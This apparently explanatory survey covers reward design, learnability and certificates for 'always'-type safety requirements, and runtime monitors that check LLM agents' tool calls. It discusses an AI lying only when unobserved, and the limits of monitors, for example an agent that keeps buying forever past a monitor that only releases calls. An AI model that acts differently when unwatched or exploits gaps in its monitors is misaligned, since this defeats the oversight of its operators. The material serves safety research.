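2. Change the probabilities very slightly. The repair now has a tiny chance of success, and the worn gate has a tiny chance of jamming each hour.
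3. The values barely change. Nearly all the weight in a discounted sum falls on the early hours, and the worn gate will almost certainly survive those. Leaving the gate alone still has the higher value.
4. But leaving it alone now leads to certain failure at some time, whereas the repair might last forever. The proposed reward favours the wrong choice.

Several published methods translate temporal logic into discounted rewards anyway, and are correct if γ or a similar setting is high enough, but how high it must be depends on the unknown probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls their objectives "LTL-in-the-limit" because they match the original formula only in a limit that nobody can reach.

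### Tasks that need more than a reward for each step

Besides discounting, the form of the reward can be an obstacle. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks such rewards can express. They define one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if the acceptable policies all tie for the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment with a given discount factor, and deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

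"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks have no Markov reward function that captures them. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another requires an agent with two states and two actions to take a different action in each state. Two policies satisfy this requirement, but any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states.

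The requirement to act the same whether or not anyone is observing runs into the same difficulty. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being observed and then either tells the truth or lies. There are four policies, and the value of each is the average of its reward when observed and its reward when unobserved. The two consistent policies together use the same four rewards as the two inconsistent ones, so the two pairs have the same total value. This means no reward function can make both consistent policies score higher than both inconsistent ones. A designer could reward honesty in both situations, but that expresses a different requirement, one that rules out consistent lying.

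Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

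Designers need more than a counterexample to determine whether a particular task is affected, so *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. A plain "always" in a known environment is often unaffected, because a simple penalty expresses it if some policy is perfectly safe and nothing else earns reward.

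### Average reward and a memory of violations

One reply to these results is to stop discounting and use a policy's *average reward*, the long-run average of its expected reward per step, so that distant steps count as much as early ones. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) also recommends average reward for continuing tasks, for a different reason. A neural network can't represent every possible policy, and among those it can represent, one may have the highest discounted value from some states and another from others, so there may be no best policy.

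Average reward can also fail to reflect violations, because no single step affects an average over infinitely many steps. Suppose the operator earns 1 for each hour without a violation and 0 otherwise, and violations happen at hours 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever. There are 20 violations in the first million hours, but the long-run average reward is still 1, the same as for a perfect record.

The solution is to give the reward a memory. A *reward machine* is an automaton that follows the run and sets the reward according to what it has recorded. It works like the automaton that recorded approvals and payments. For "always", it needs to record only whether a violation has happened. It gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Over unlimited time, a run's average reward is 1 if it never violates the condition and 0 if it ever does, so a policy's average reward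 equals its probability of keeping the condition true forever. For the worn gate, repairing scores 0.9 and leaving it alone scores 0. Alur and colleagues prove that this kind of translation works for every safety requirement of the form "always φ" and for reaching a target, whatever the probabilities are.

They left open whether reward machines with average reward could handle all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that they can. The result covers all *omega-regular* requirements, which are those a finite automaton can check by reading an endless run, including all LTL formulas. The translation from requirements to rewards *preserves optimality*, meaning that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of meeting the requirement.

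The paper first shows that the memory is necessary, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward has no memory, a car that visits once and then stays put forever gets the same average reward as a car that never visits, because a single visit doesn't change the long-run average. A reward machine that counts the visits can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

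Requirements such as "b happens infinitely often" are harder to express. Alur and colleagues show that no single reward machine whose only input is whether b is true works in every environment. A run in which b happens infinitely often but very rarely can earn less reward than one in which b happens all the time. An option with a 99% chance of making b happen frequently can therefore score higher than one that is certain to make b happen infinitely often, but rarely.

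The 2024 construction avoids this by building a separate machine for each set of states and actions. The machine records each kind of step that has occurred and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent keeps to a pattern of actions that, based on that record, will meet the requirement. The reservoir has 12 states with an acceptable level, two commands and two kinds of weather, which makes 48 possible steps. A machine that records which of them have occurred could need 2⁴⁸ memory states, about 280 trillion. If designers know in advance which steps are possible, the machine can be as small as the automaton for the requirement.

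In practice, researchers usually translate the formula into an automaton, run it alongside the environment and reward the agent for the automaton's progress. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still uses this method for tasks such as visiting A, B and C in order while never entering D.

### What finite experience cannot reveal

A correct reward is useful only if a learner can find a good policy for it. Suppose the reservoir has a north gate and a south gate, and the operator can use either. Exactly one gate is faulty, but nobody knows which. In each hour of use, the faulty gate jams with probability p, and the reservoir overflows if it does.

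Suppose p is one in a million and the operator can test the gates for 10,000 hours, which is more than a year. Even if the operator spends all that time on the faulty gate, the chance of seeing it fail is only about 1%. Without a failure, the two gates look identical, so the operator has to guess and is wrong half the time. A policy that always uses the faulty gate is certain to fail eventually, whereas the sound gate never fails.

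If the reservoir had to stay safe for only 24 hours, a wrong guess would hardly matter, because the faulty gate would fail in that time with probability 0.000024. Over unlimited time, a wrong guess confuses a reservoir that is always safe with one that is sure to become unsafe. More testing doesn't remove the problem, because any amount of testing can miss the fault if p is small enough.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a similar pair of environments to prove a general theorem. The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that it is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions,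 but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL requirement is learnable in this sense exactly when a fixed number of steps always decides whether a run meets it. "Safe for the first 24 hours" qualifies. "Always safe", "eventually reaches the target" and "every request eventually gets an answer" do not. In their pair of environments, any algorithm with the guarantee needs at least

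log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. As p approaches 0, the number grows without limit.

They also tested several published algorithms on these environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples as p fell. Since users don't know p, they can't tell how many samples are enough.

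Alur and colleagues independently proved that "always" requirements have no PAC algorithm. They also explained that discounted rewards do have such algorithms because a tiny error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in the discounted value, so a learner can work with rough estimates. The same insensitivity to small differences in probability is why a discounted reward ranks the worn gate above the repair.

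Learning in the limit is still possible. The 2024 paper on omega-regular objectives gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses γ = 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and an error probability of 1/k². These error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every successful round returns an optimal policy. But nobody can tell when that round has been reached, so the result is little help to an operator who has to choose a gate today.

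Another option is to settle for a finite horizon. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a temporal logic for finite runs. After learning, its algorithm fixes the agents' policies, runs them again and calculates an interval for the probability that each objective holds.

### Assuming that rare events are not too rare

The negative results allow an adversary to make p arbitrarily small. If the operator knows that any fault has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing up each hour, the operator can tell the gates apart by testing them. A faulty gate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 hours of testing, about four months, without showing its fault.

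Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, turn this idea into a guarantee for all omega-regular requirements. Their algorithm needs to know how long a run must be before it shows what will happen in the long term. They call this the *ε-recurrence time*. It is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in some set that it will never leave, and has done so at least twice. If a user doesn't know this time but knows that every possible step has a probability of at least p, it is at most

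2n · log(ε/2) / log(1 − pⁿ)

where n is the number of states.

This bound can be very loose. For the reservoir's 16 states, with wet and dry hours equally likely and ε = 5%, it is about 7.7 million hours, or nearly 900 years. The real recurrence time may be far shorter, but the user would need another way to find that out.

The algorithm keeps an estimate of the environment and treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to success. It therefore keeps trying unfamiliar actions until it has enough data on them. This makes learning efficient but is unsafe on a real reservoir, since some of those actions may cause a flood. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the learning has to happen in a simulator or somewhere else where violations do no damage.

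The lower bound also has to come from somewhere other than the samples. An engineer may be able to derive one from the physics of a gate, but it is much harder to say how rare an unusual instruction to an AI agent could be.

Yang and colleagues mention a more modest alternative, in which the algorithm returns the best policy it has found and an estimate of how far that policy might be from optimal. The estimate can be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

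### Learning in a single uninterrupted run

Many of these methods also assume that the learner can return to the starting state whenever it needs to, which a town can't do with its reservoir. Kazemi and colleagues study learning in one uninterrupted run and translate requirements into average rewards for that setting.

Their method covers *absolute liveness* requirements, which remain satisfied if we add any finite beginning to a run that satisfies them. "Eventually a", "a again and again" and "from some moment on, always a" all qualify. "Always a, from the first step" doesn't, because adding a beginning in which a is false would violate it. The closest requirement the method can express is "from some moment on, always a" (F G a), which permits any finite number of violations. This restriction is natural for a system that has only one run and will make mistakes during it, but it excludes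 many of the conditions that people most want an AI system to keep.

Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the environment is *communicating*, which means that some policy can get from any state to any other. An empty reservoir can refill, but nobody can take back a leaked password. (They extend the method to environments with some states that the system eventually leaves for good, at the price of covering fewer requirements.)

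In their translation, an automaton follows the run and the learner earns 1 for each step that the automaton accepts. With some requirements, such as "from some moment on, always a, or from some moment on, always not a", the automaton has to commit to one of the two alternatives, and a learner that chose the wrong one would be stuck. The learner may therefore also reset the automaton for a penalty, without changing anything in the environment. If the penalty is large enough, the best policies reset only finitely often and maximise the probability of meeting the requirement. How large it must be depends on the environment.

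In one experiment without restarts, Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two older ones based on discounting. For each method and task, they sampled 200 combinations of learning settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. On every task, the new method met the requirement with probability 1 under some combinations, while on many tasks the older methods failed under all 200.

In a second experiment, the older methods could restart and the new one still could not. The new method was the fastest on three of ten tasks and tied on one. On the largest grid, it took 16.4 seconds, while the older methods took 3.5 and 3.1. All the environments were small (4 to 2,592 states), so the experiments support the theory but don't show how the method would do with a large neural network.

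### Limiting the cost instead

Designers can also keep the requirement out of the reward. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most methods for such problems use cumulative cost.

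A limit on expected cost allows violations as long as their average cost stays within the limit. Suppose each violation costs 1 and the limit is 0.1. A policy that commits one violation in every tenth run meets the limit. So does a policy that commits 100 violations in one run out of a thousand and none in the others.

A limit of exactly 0, however, is in theory a faithful version of "always". Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of 0 means that a violation has probability 0, even if the costs are discounted, and no amount of reward can make up for a violation. But if every policy carries some risk, as with the worn gate, no policy satisfies the constraint. A learner also has only estimates of the expected cost. In the example with two gates, the estimated cost of the faulty gate is exactly 0 until the first failure.

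Other versions constrain each run instead of the average over runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one in which the discounted total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. This excludes the rare run with 100 violations at the start, but later costs are discounted so heavily that, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01, a policy may violate the condition at every step from step 917 onwards. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training, including one that forbids any visit to an unsafe state. That constraint expresses "always", but the learner then needs a way to recognise a dangerous action before trying it, such as a shield.

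A limit on expected cost can also guarantee a *probability* of safety over a finite horizon. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unsafe state a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and requires the expected total from step 0 to step T to be at most 0. The total equals the number of visits to unsafe states minus δ. The constraint therefore keeps the expected number of these visits at or below δ, and the probability of at least one visit can't exceed that expected number.

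The constraint is stricter than necessary. If δ is 5% and 1% of runs spend 100 steps in unsafe states, the expected number of unsafe steps is 1, so the policy violates the constraint even though 99% of its runs are safe.

With discounting, the guarantee no longer holds exactly, because late violations count for too little. The paper restores it by shrinking the constraint's allowance enough to catch violations even if they all happen at step T. For γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the allowance becomes about 2,300 times smaller, so the learner has to be much more cautious in the early steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) likewise tightens its cost constraints to keep a system safe with a chosen probability up to a chosen horizon. Even without discounting, the allowance δ/(T + 1) shrinks towards 0 as the horizon grows, so a designer who wants such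 a guarantee has to decide how long it should last.

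## What does "always" mean when every step carries some risk?

If a system fails with probability p at each step, independently of earlier steps, it survives t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. For any p above 0, this probability tends to 0 as t grows, because each step multiplies it by 1 − p, which is less than 1.

Suppose a controller takes ten steps a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each. A million steps take about 28 hours, and by then there is a 63% chance that the controller has failed. If each step were ten times safer, it would take about 12 days to reach the same 63%, but the controller would still be certain to fail eventually.

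Failure is certain even if the steps aren't independent, as long as the risk at each step is at least p, whatever has happened so far. A system has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk keeps shrinking or disappears.

### Risk that falls fast enough

Suppose the risk at step t is 0.01/t², which is 1% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and 0.11% at the third. The probability of ever failing is at most the sum of the risks:

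0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

The system therefore survives forever with probability above 98%.

A risk of 0.01/t also falls towards 0, but so slowly that its sum grows without limit. If the steps are independent, the system is therefore certain to fail eventually. However, the probability of failure would take about 7 × 10²⁹ steps to reach one half. At ten steps a second, that is far longer than the age of the universe. Such a distant failure, though certain, can matter much less than a 63% chance of failure by tomorrow evening.

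One way to make risk fall is to check later steps more thoroughly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, in a version that takes over a million moves. A system with a 1% error rate per move would be expected to fail after about 100 moves. Their system asks for each move separately and keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability 99% and there is only one wrong alternative, the wrong move wins with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ).

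With a fixed k, the risk per step is constant again, so the system would eventually fail on an endless task. Keeping the risk below 0.01/t² would require k to grow by only about one vote each time t grows tenfold. A lead of one vote is enough at the first step, and eight at the millionth.

### Failures with a common cause

This calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If a model is more likely to choose a particular wrong move than the right one, more votes make that wrong move more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues' method therefore needs steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. They also discard answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, which may indicate errors that several samples share. If all the votes are wrong together at one step in a billion, adding votes cannot bring the risk per step below one in a billion.

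A common cause can also make survival more likely than the risk per step suggests. Suppose one controller in a million has a flaw that makes it fail at every step, and the others never fail. A controller picked at random has a one-in-a-million risk of failure at each step, but a 99.9999% chance of never failing. Adding up the risks always gives a valid upper limit on the probability of failure, but here the limit is far above the true probability.

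Differences between systems can also make risk appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose half the controllers in a group have a fault that makes them fail with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step, and the other half never fail. The average risk at the first step is 1 in 2,000. After 5,000 steps, nearly all the faulty controllers have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is about 1 in 150,000, although no controller has become safer.

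The same problem affects measurements of AI agents. Researchers often describe an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time. If so, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, and the horizon for 80% success is about a third as long. The horizon for 99% success would be about a seventieth as long, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

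Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves behind this conclusion can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that agents' risk rises over a run. These results give little reason to expect an agent's risk to fall by itself.

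### Bounding the total risk with one function

Adding up risks requires knowing the risk at every step. A *supermartingale certificate* avoids this by using a function V of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every failure state.
- From any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever failing is then at most the value of V at the start.

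This is because, if each run is frozen at its first failure, the average of V over all runs never rises above its starting value. After T steps, V is at least 1 in the runs that have failed and at least 0 in the others, so the average is at least the probability of having failed. That probability is therefore at most the starting value for every T, so the bound holds over unlimited time.

For example, suppose the town pays for repairs to its reservoir from a fund. Each week the fund gains 1 unit with probability 2/3 or loses 1 unit with probability 1/3, and it fails if it reaches 0. If it holds x units, we can use V = (1/2)ˣ, which is 1 when x is 0. The average value a week later is

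2/3 × (1/2)ˣ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ˣ⁻¹ = (1/2)ˣ

so V doesn't rise on average. A fund that starts with 10 units will therefore ever run out with probability at most 1 in 1,024. It can last forever because it tends to grow, which makes the risk of running out fall quickly.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) proves that every true safety bound has a certificate. For example, a system stays safe forever with probability at least 98% if and only if some certificate has a starting value of at most 2%. One such certificate is the probability of ever failing from each state, but finding a formula for it may be as hard as the original problem.

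### When the disturbances never stop

Suppose the town spends whatever the fund holds above 20 units. Twenty losing weeks in a row would then empty the fund from any level. The chance of this in any given 20 weeks is only about 1 in 3.5 billion, but over unlimited time such a streak is certain to happen. The fund is therefore certain to run out eventually, so no certificate can have a starting value below 1.

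Many machines are in the same position because they operate within fixed limits and the disturbances never stop. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, therefore use a weaker condition, which lets V rise on average by up to c per step. The probability of failing within T steps is then at most

V(start) + c × T

For the capped fund, the same V rises on average only when the fund is full, and then by about 0.0000003. A fund that starts full has at most a 0.017% chance of running out within ten years. But this limit grows every week, and after about 60,000 years it passes 100% and no longer rules anything out.

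Steinhardt and Tedrake extended the computer search for barrier certificates from *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* to this weaker condition. One of their examples is a pendulum that a controller balances upright despite random disturbances. They proved that, for a fairly large range of starting positions, the pendulum had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of tilting more than 30 degrees within an hour. They estimated the true probability for the best starting positions at about 1 in 10 billion, so the proved limit was very cautious.

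Promises of perfect safety under random disturbances need particular care. A 2021 paper proposed a condition on control barrier functions that was supposed to keep such systems safe with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a small counterexample, explains the error in the proof and derives a modified condition that does guarantee safety.

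### Certificates for more requirements and uncertain models

Recent work extends certificates to requirements other than "never fail". *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gave the first certificate that bounds the probability of meeting any omega-regular requirement, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", in systems with infinitely many states. Abate and Ichtchenko's rules for these requirements also guarantee that a certificate exists if the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For probabilities below 1, the certificate's bound can be as close to the true value as the user likes.

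A certificate is only as reliable as the probabilities it assumes. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate, as part of the state, so that one certificate can cover every value within given limits. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, the value function of a policy in reinforcement learning can be turned into a certificate if the policy meets its requirement with probability 1 and some technical conditions hold. A learning algorithm could then propose certificates for a separate program to check, though the paper tests this only in small grid worlds.

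If the real system may differ from the model, a monitor can check the certificate while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that works by placing bets. In the paper's example, a robot moves towards a target and, according to the model, slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on slips, winning three quarters of its stake when the robot slips and losing a quarter when it doesn't. These odds are fair if the model is right. If the robot is on a slope and slips more often, the monitor's balance tends to grow.

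The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 100 units. As long as the model is right, this money is a supermartingale, so the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most 1/100, even if the robot runs forever. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor can still miss a fault or find it too late.

### Exploring everything includes exploring the traps

An agent that learns by trial and error also accumulates risk. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in the long run in every environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" means doing as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap can still be optimal.

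"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever, and proves that with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to bring its destruction about. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have that ability.

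The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. Everything it has seen fits an environment in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that never makes that try isn't optimal there, so it must try every course of action again and again.
2. If one of these destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n tries with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0.

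Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming a communicating environment, in which every mistake is reversible. Without that assumption, designers can't guarantee that an agent will become optimal everywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, may stop exploring once it judges that the risk outweighs the benefits.

Cohen and colleagues propose another agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to 0. Leaving exploration to the mentor protects Mentee from reckless exploration only if the mentor avoids the traps.

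### Recovering from failure

Since many systems can't avoid failure forever, designers often require them to recover instead. In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced *self-stabilisation* for networks of machines. A self-stabilising system returns to correct behaviour from any state, even if a fault has scrambled its memory. Researchers now usually describe this with two conditions on a set of acceptable states:

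- *Closure:* from an acceptable state, every step leads to an acceptable state.
- *Convergence:* from any state at all, the system reaches an acceptable state after finitely many steps.

Closure is the step property of an inductive invariant, and convergence is a goal to reach, which usually needs a ranking function.

The reservoir policy that sends "open" only when the level is 5 and the gate is closed has closure, because it never leaves the nine safe states. But it lacks convergence. If a burst pipe upstream fills the reservoir to level 7 while the gate is closed, the policy keeps the gate closed forever. The proof of safety didn't cover this case because the policy never reaches that state by itself.

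We can fix the policy by also sending "open" at levels 6 and 7 with the gate closed, and at level 7 with the gate open. The reservoir then returns from any of these states to the nine safe ones within two hours. No policy can do this for an empty reservoir in dry weather, which can return to the safe states only after it rains.

Recovery can also fail because new disturbances keep arriving. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, call a condition *k-maintainable* if some policy can always restore it within k steps when nothing interferes during those steps. Their main example is a database whose records must stay consistent. An update may make the records inconsistent, and automatic rules then make further changes to repair them. If a repair takes at most k steps of t seconds each, the database can guarantee enough time for it by accepting at most one update every k ×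 t seconds. With five steps of 0.2 seconds, that is at most one update a second.

*Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues) explains why temporal logic doesn't capture this directly. Suppose a customer service agent has to keep its inbox empty. "The inbox is always empty" is too strict, because each new message violates it. "The inbox is empty again and again" is also too strict, because messages may arrive faster than anybody could answer them. A diligent agent and a lazy one would then both violate the requirement. To distinguish them, we need runs that record which changes the agent made and which came from outside.

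Baral and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a k-maintaining policy, or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of states. But k-maintainability guarantees nothing while disturbances continue. For that case, Nakamura and colleagues define a stronger version in which the agent must succeed within k steps even if up to l of them are disturbances.

Another approach is to measure how much of the time a system works. Its *long-run availability* is

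average working time / (average working time + average repair time)

The controller from the start of this section works for 100,000 seconds on average before it fails. If it restarts in one second, its availability is 99.999%, even though it fails about 315 times a year. A controller that fails once a year and takes 315 seconds to restart has the same availability.

### Harm that cannot be undone

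These requirements suit an inbox or a database because the harm ends when the condition is restored. A system that has published private medical records can go back to publishing nothing, but the records are still public. If we add a memory of past events to the state, as we did for safety properties, "has published private data" stays true forever once it becomes true. The system then cannot converge back to the condition, however many undisturbed steps it takes.

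Availability has the same weakness, because it would count a one-second leak as one second of lost service. If one in a thousand of the controller's failures does permanent harm, 315 failures a year give a 27% chance of permanent harm each year, even at 99.999% availability.

Designers therefore have to limit the total probability of irreversible harm, either over all time or within a chosen horizon. Suppose the chance of permanent harm over ten years must stay below 1%. At ten steps a second, the controller takes about 3.2 billion steps, so the average risk per step must be below about 3 in a trillion. Confirming this with 95% confidence by testing alone would require running the controller for about 3,000 years, or 3,000 independent copies for a year, without any permanent harm.

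## How are such requirements written and enforced for today's AI agents?

A refund paid to an impostor is hard to recover, so a company whose AI agent handles refunds wants to stop a wrong refund before it is paid. An agent built on a language model acts through *tool calls*. The model writes a function's name and arguments, such as a refund of $50 on a certain order, and an ordinary program runs the function and returns the result. A monitor between the model and that program can check each call before the program runs it. As an example, we can turn the rule "no refund before the customer's identity is verified" into a working monitor.

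### From a sentence to a monitor

Before writing a requirement, someone has to decide what counts as a step of the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that treats each of the agent's actions as one step. ContrAgent adds each tool result to the record of the call that produced it, so "next" always means the agent's next action. The run leaves out the model's reasoning, which affects nothing outside the model until it leads to a call.

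The next step is to define the *predicates*, tests that a program can run on a call and on the session's records. "Refund" is easy to define, since it is true whenever the agent calls the refund tool. "Verified" is harder, because calling the identity check is not enough. The check may fail, or it may succeed for Alice, who then asks for a refund on Bob's order.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar rule that shows how much a plain sentence can leave out. The written policy tells a shop's agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. The formal version lets the agent view an order only if it has already looked up a user by email, the lookup succeeded, that user owns the order, and the order exists.

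With the two predicates in place, the refund rule has the same form as the earlier rule about approvals and payments:

(G not refund) or ((not refund) U verified)

This still doesn't protect Bob, because one verification covers every later refund. ContrAgent can store a fact such as the verified customer's account number and compare it with the account in each refund call. The rule then becomes

G (refund → account in the call = verified account)

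The stored number is empty before any verification, so no refund passes. The state now includes the relevant history, as in the section on proofs.

A small difference between formulas can change which sessions count as violations. The worked example in Xiao and colleagues' paper forbids refunds before an approval but also requires an approval to occur, so a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would end in a violation.

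A program can compile the original formula into the kind of automaton that recorded approvals and payments. ContrAgent saves work by keeping only the part of the formula that still has to be satisfied and rewriting it after each step. The computation needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the session. Here is a short session under the first version of the rule.

| Proposed call | Decision | What the rule still requires |
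|---|---|---|
| look up opening hours | allow | no refund until verification |
| refund $50 | block | no refund until verification |
| check identity (fails) | allow | no refund until verification |
| check identity (succeeds) | allow | nothing |
| refund $50 | allow | nothing |

ContrAgent removes a blocked call from its record, so the agent can still complete the refund properly later. It also sends the model a message that identifies the rule and, where possible, suggests what to do first. Rules can also be written to redirect an offending call to a safe alternative or pass it to a human instead of blocking it.

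Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, intervenes while the model is still writing. After each complete tool call, a logic solver checks whether the run so far, including that call, can still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If it can't, Agent-C deletes the call and the model writes another. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's possible next words, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully provide, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a limited number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error and runs no tool.

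### What a monitor can enforce

The simplest monitor can only stop a run. Fred Schneider, who had earlier defined liveness with Bowen Alpern, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument is short:

1. If a run violates the requirement, the monitor has to stop it at some step.
2. The monitor's decision depends only on what has happened so far, so it would stop every run with the same beginning.
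3. The monitor must not stop any acceptable run, so no run with this beginning is acceptable.

Every violation therefore has a bad beginning, which is the definition of a safety property.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property, because some depend on things it can't stop. A monitor on the reservoir's gate commands, for example, can't stop the rain. Refusing an action also helps only if doing nothing is safe. At level 5 with the gate closed, refusing the command to open leads to a flood after two wet hours. Shields deal with this by calculating in advance which states to avoid, but that requires a model of the environment, which the monitors for AI agents described here don't have.

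A monitor that can delay or insert actions can enforce more properties than one that can only stop the run. Suppose every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation to the customer. This is a liveness property, so stopping the run can't enforce it. The monitor could instead hold each refund until the agent sends the confirmation and then release both, or it could send the confirmation itself. Holding works only if the agent can continue without the result of the held call. If the confirmation must include a reference number that the refund call returns, the agent and the monitor will wait for each other forever.

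Even these monitors can't enforce some requirements, such as that an agent eventually stops buying things. A monitor shouldn't interfere with an agent that makes one purchase and then stops, so it must eventually release that purchase. If the agent then makes a second purchase, that one might also be the last, so the monitor must release it too. The same applies to every later purchase, so the agent can keep buying forever.

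If an agent runs forever, a monitor can never determine whether every refund eventually gets a confirmation. Most agent sessions do end, so when one is ending, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duties and counts those that remain unmet as violations. By then the refund has already been paid. A stricter rule can require the agent to send the confirmation as its next action after the refund, and ContrAgent then rejects every other action until the agent sends it.

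Agent-C has the same difficulty with rules about what must happen later. It lets an agent open a file that must be closed afterwards, because the agent can still close it, but nothing forces the agent to do so. If the model ends the session before closing the file, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. Agent-C guarantees that a finished run satisfies all the rules only when the run doesn't have this mark.

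*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 requirements for systems of cooperating agents, with examples of both kinds. It describes a financial planner in which one agent calculates risk and another invests the user's money. A monitor can enforce the rule that no investment happens before the risk calculation, but not the rule that every user request eventually gets a response. The second rule requires the designers to set a deadline or prove something about the agents themselves.

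### What the tests found

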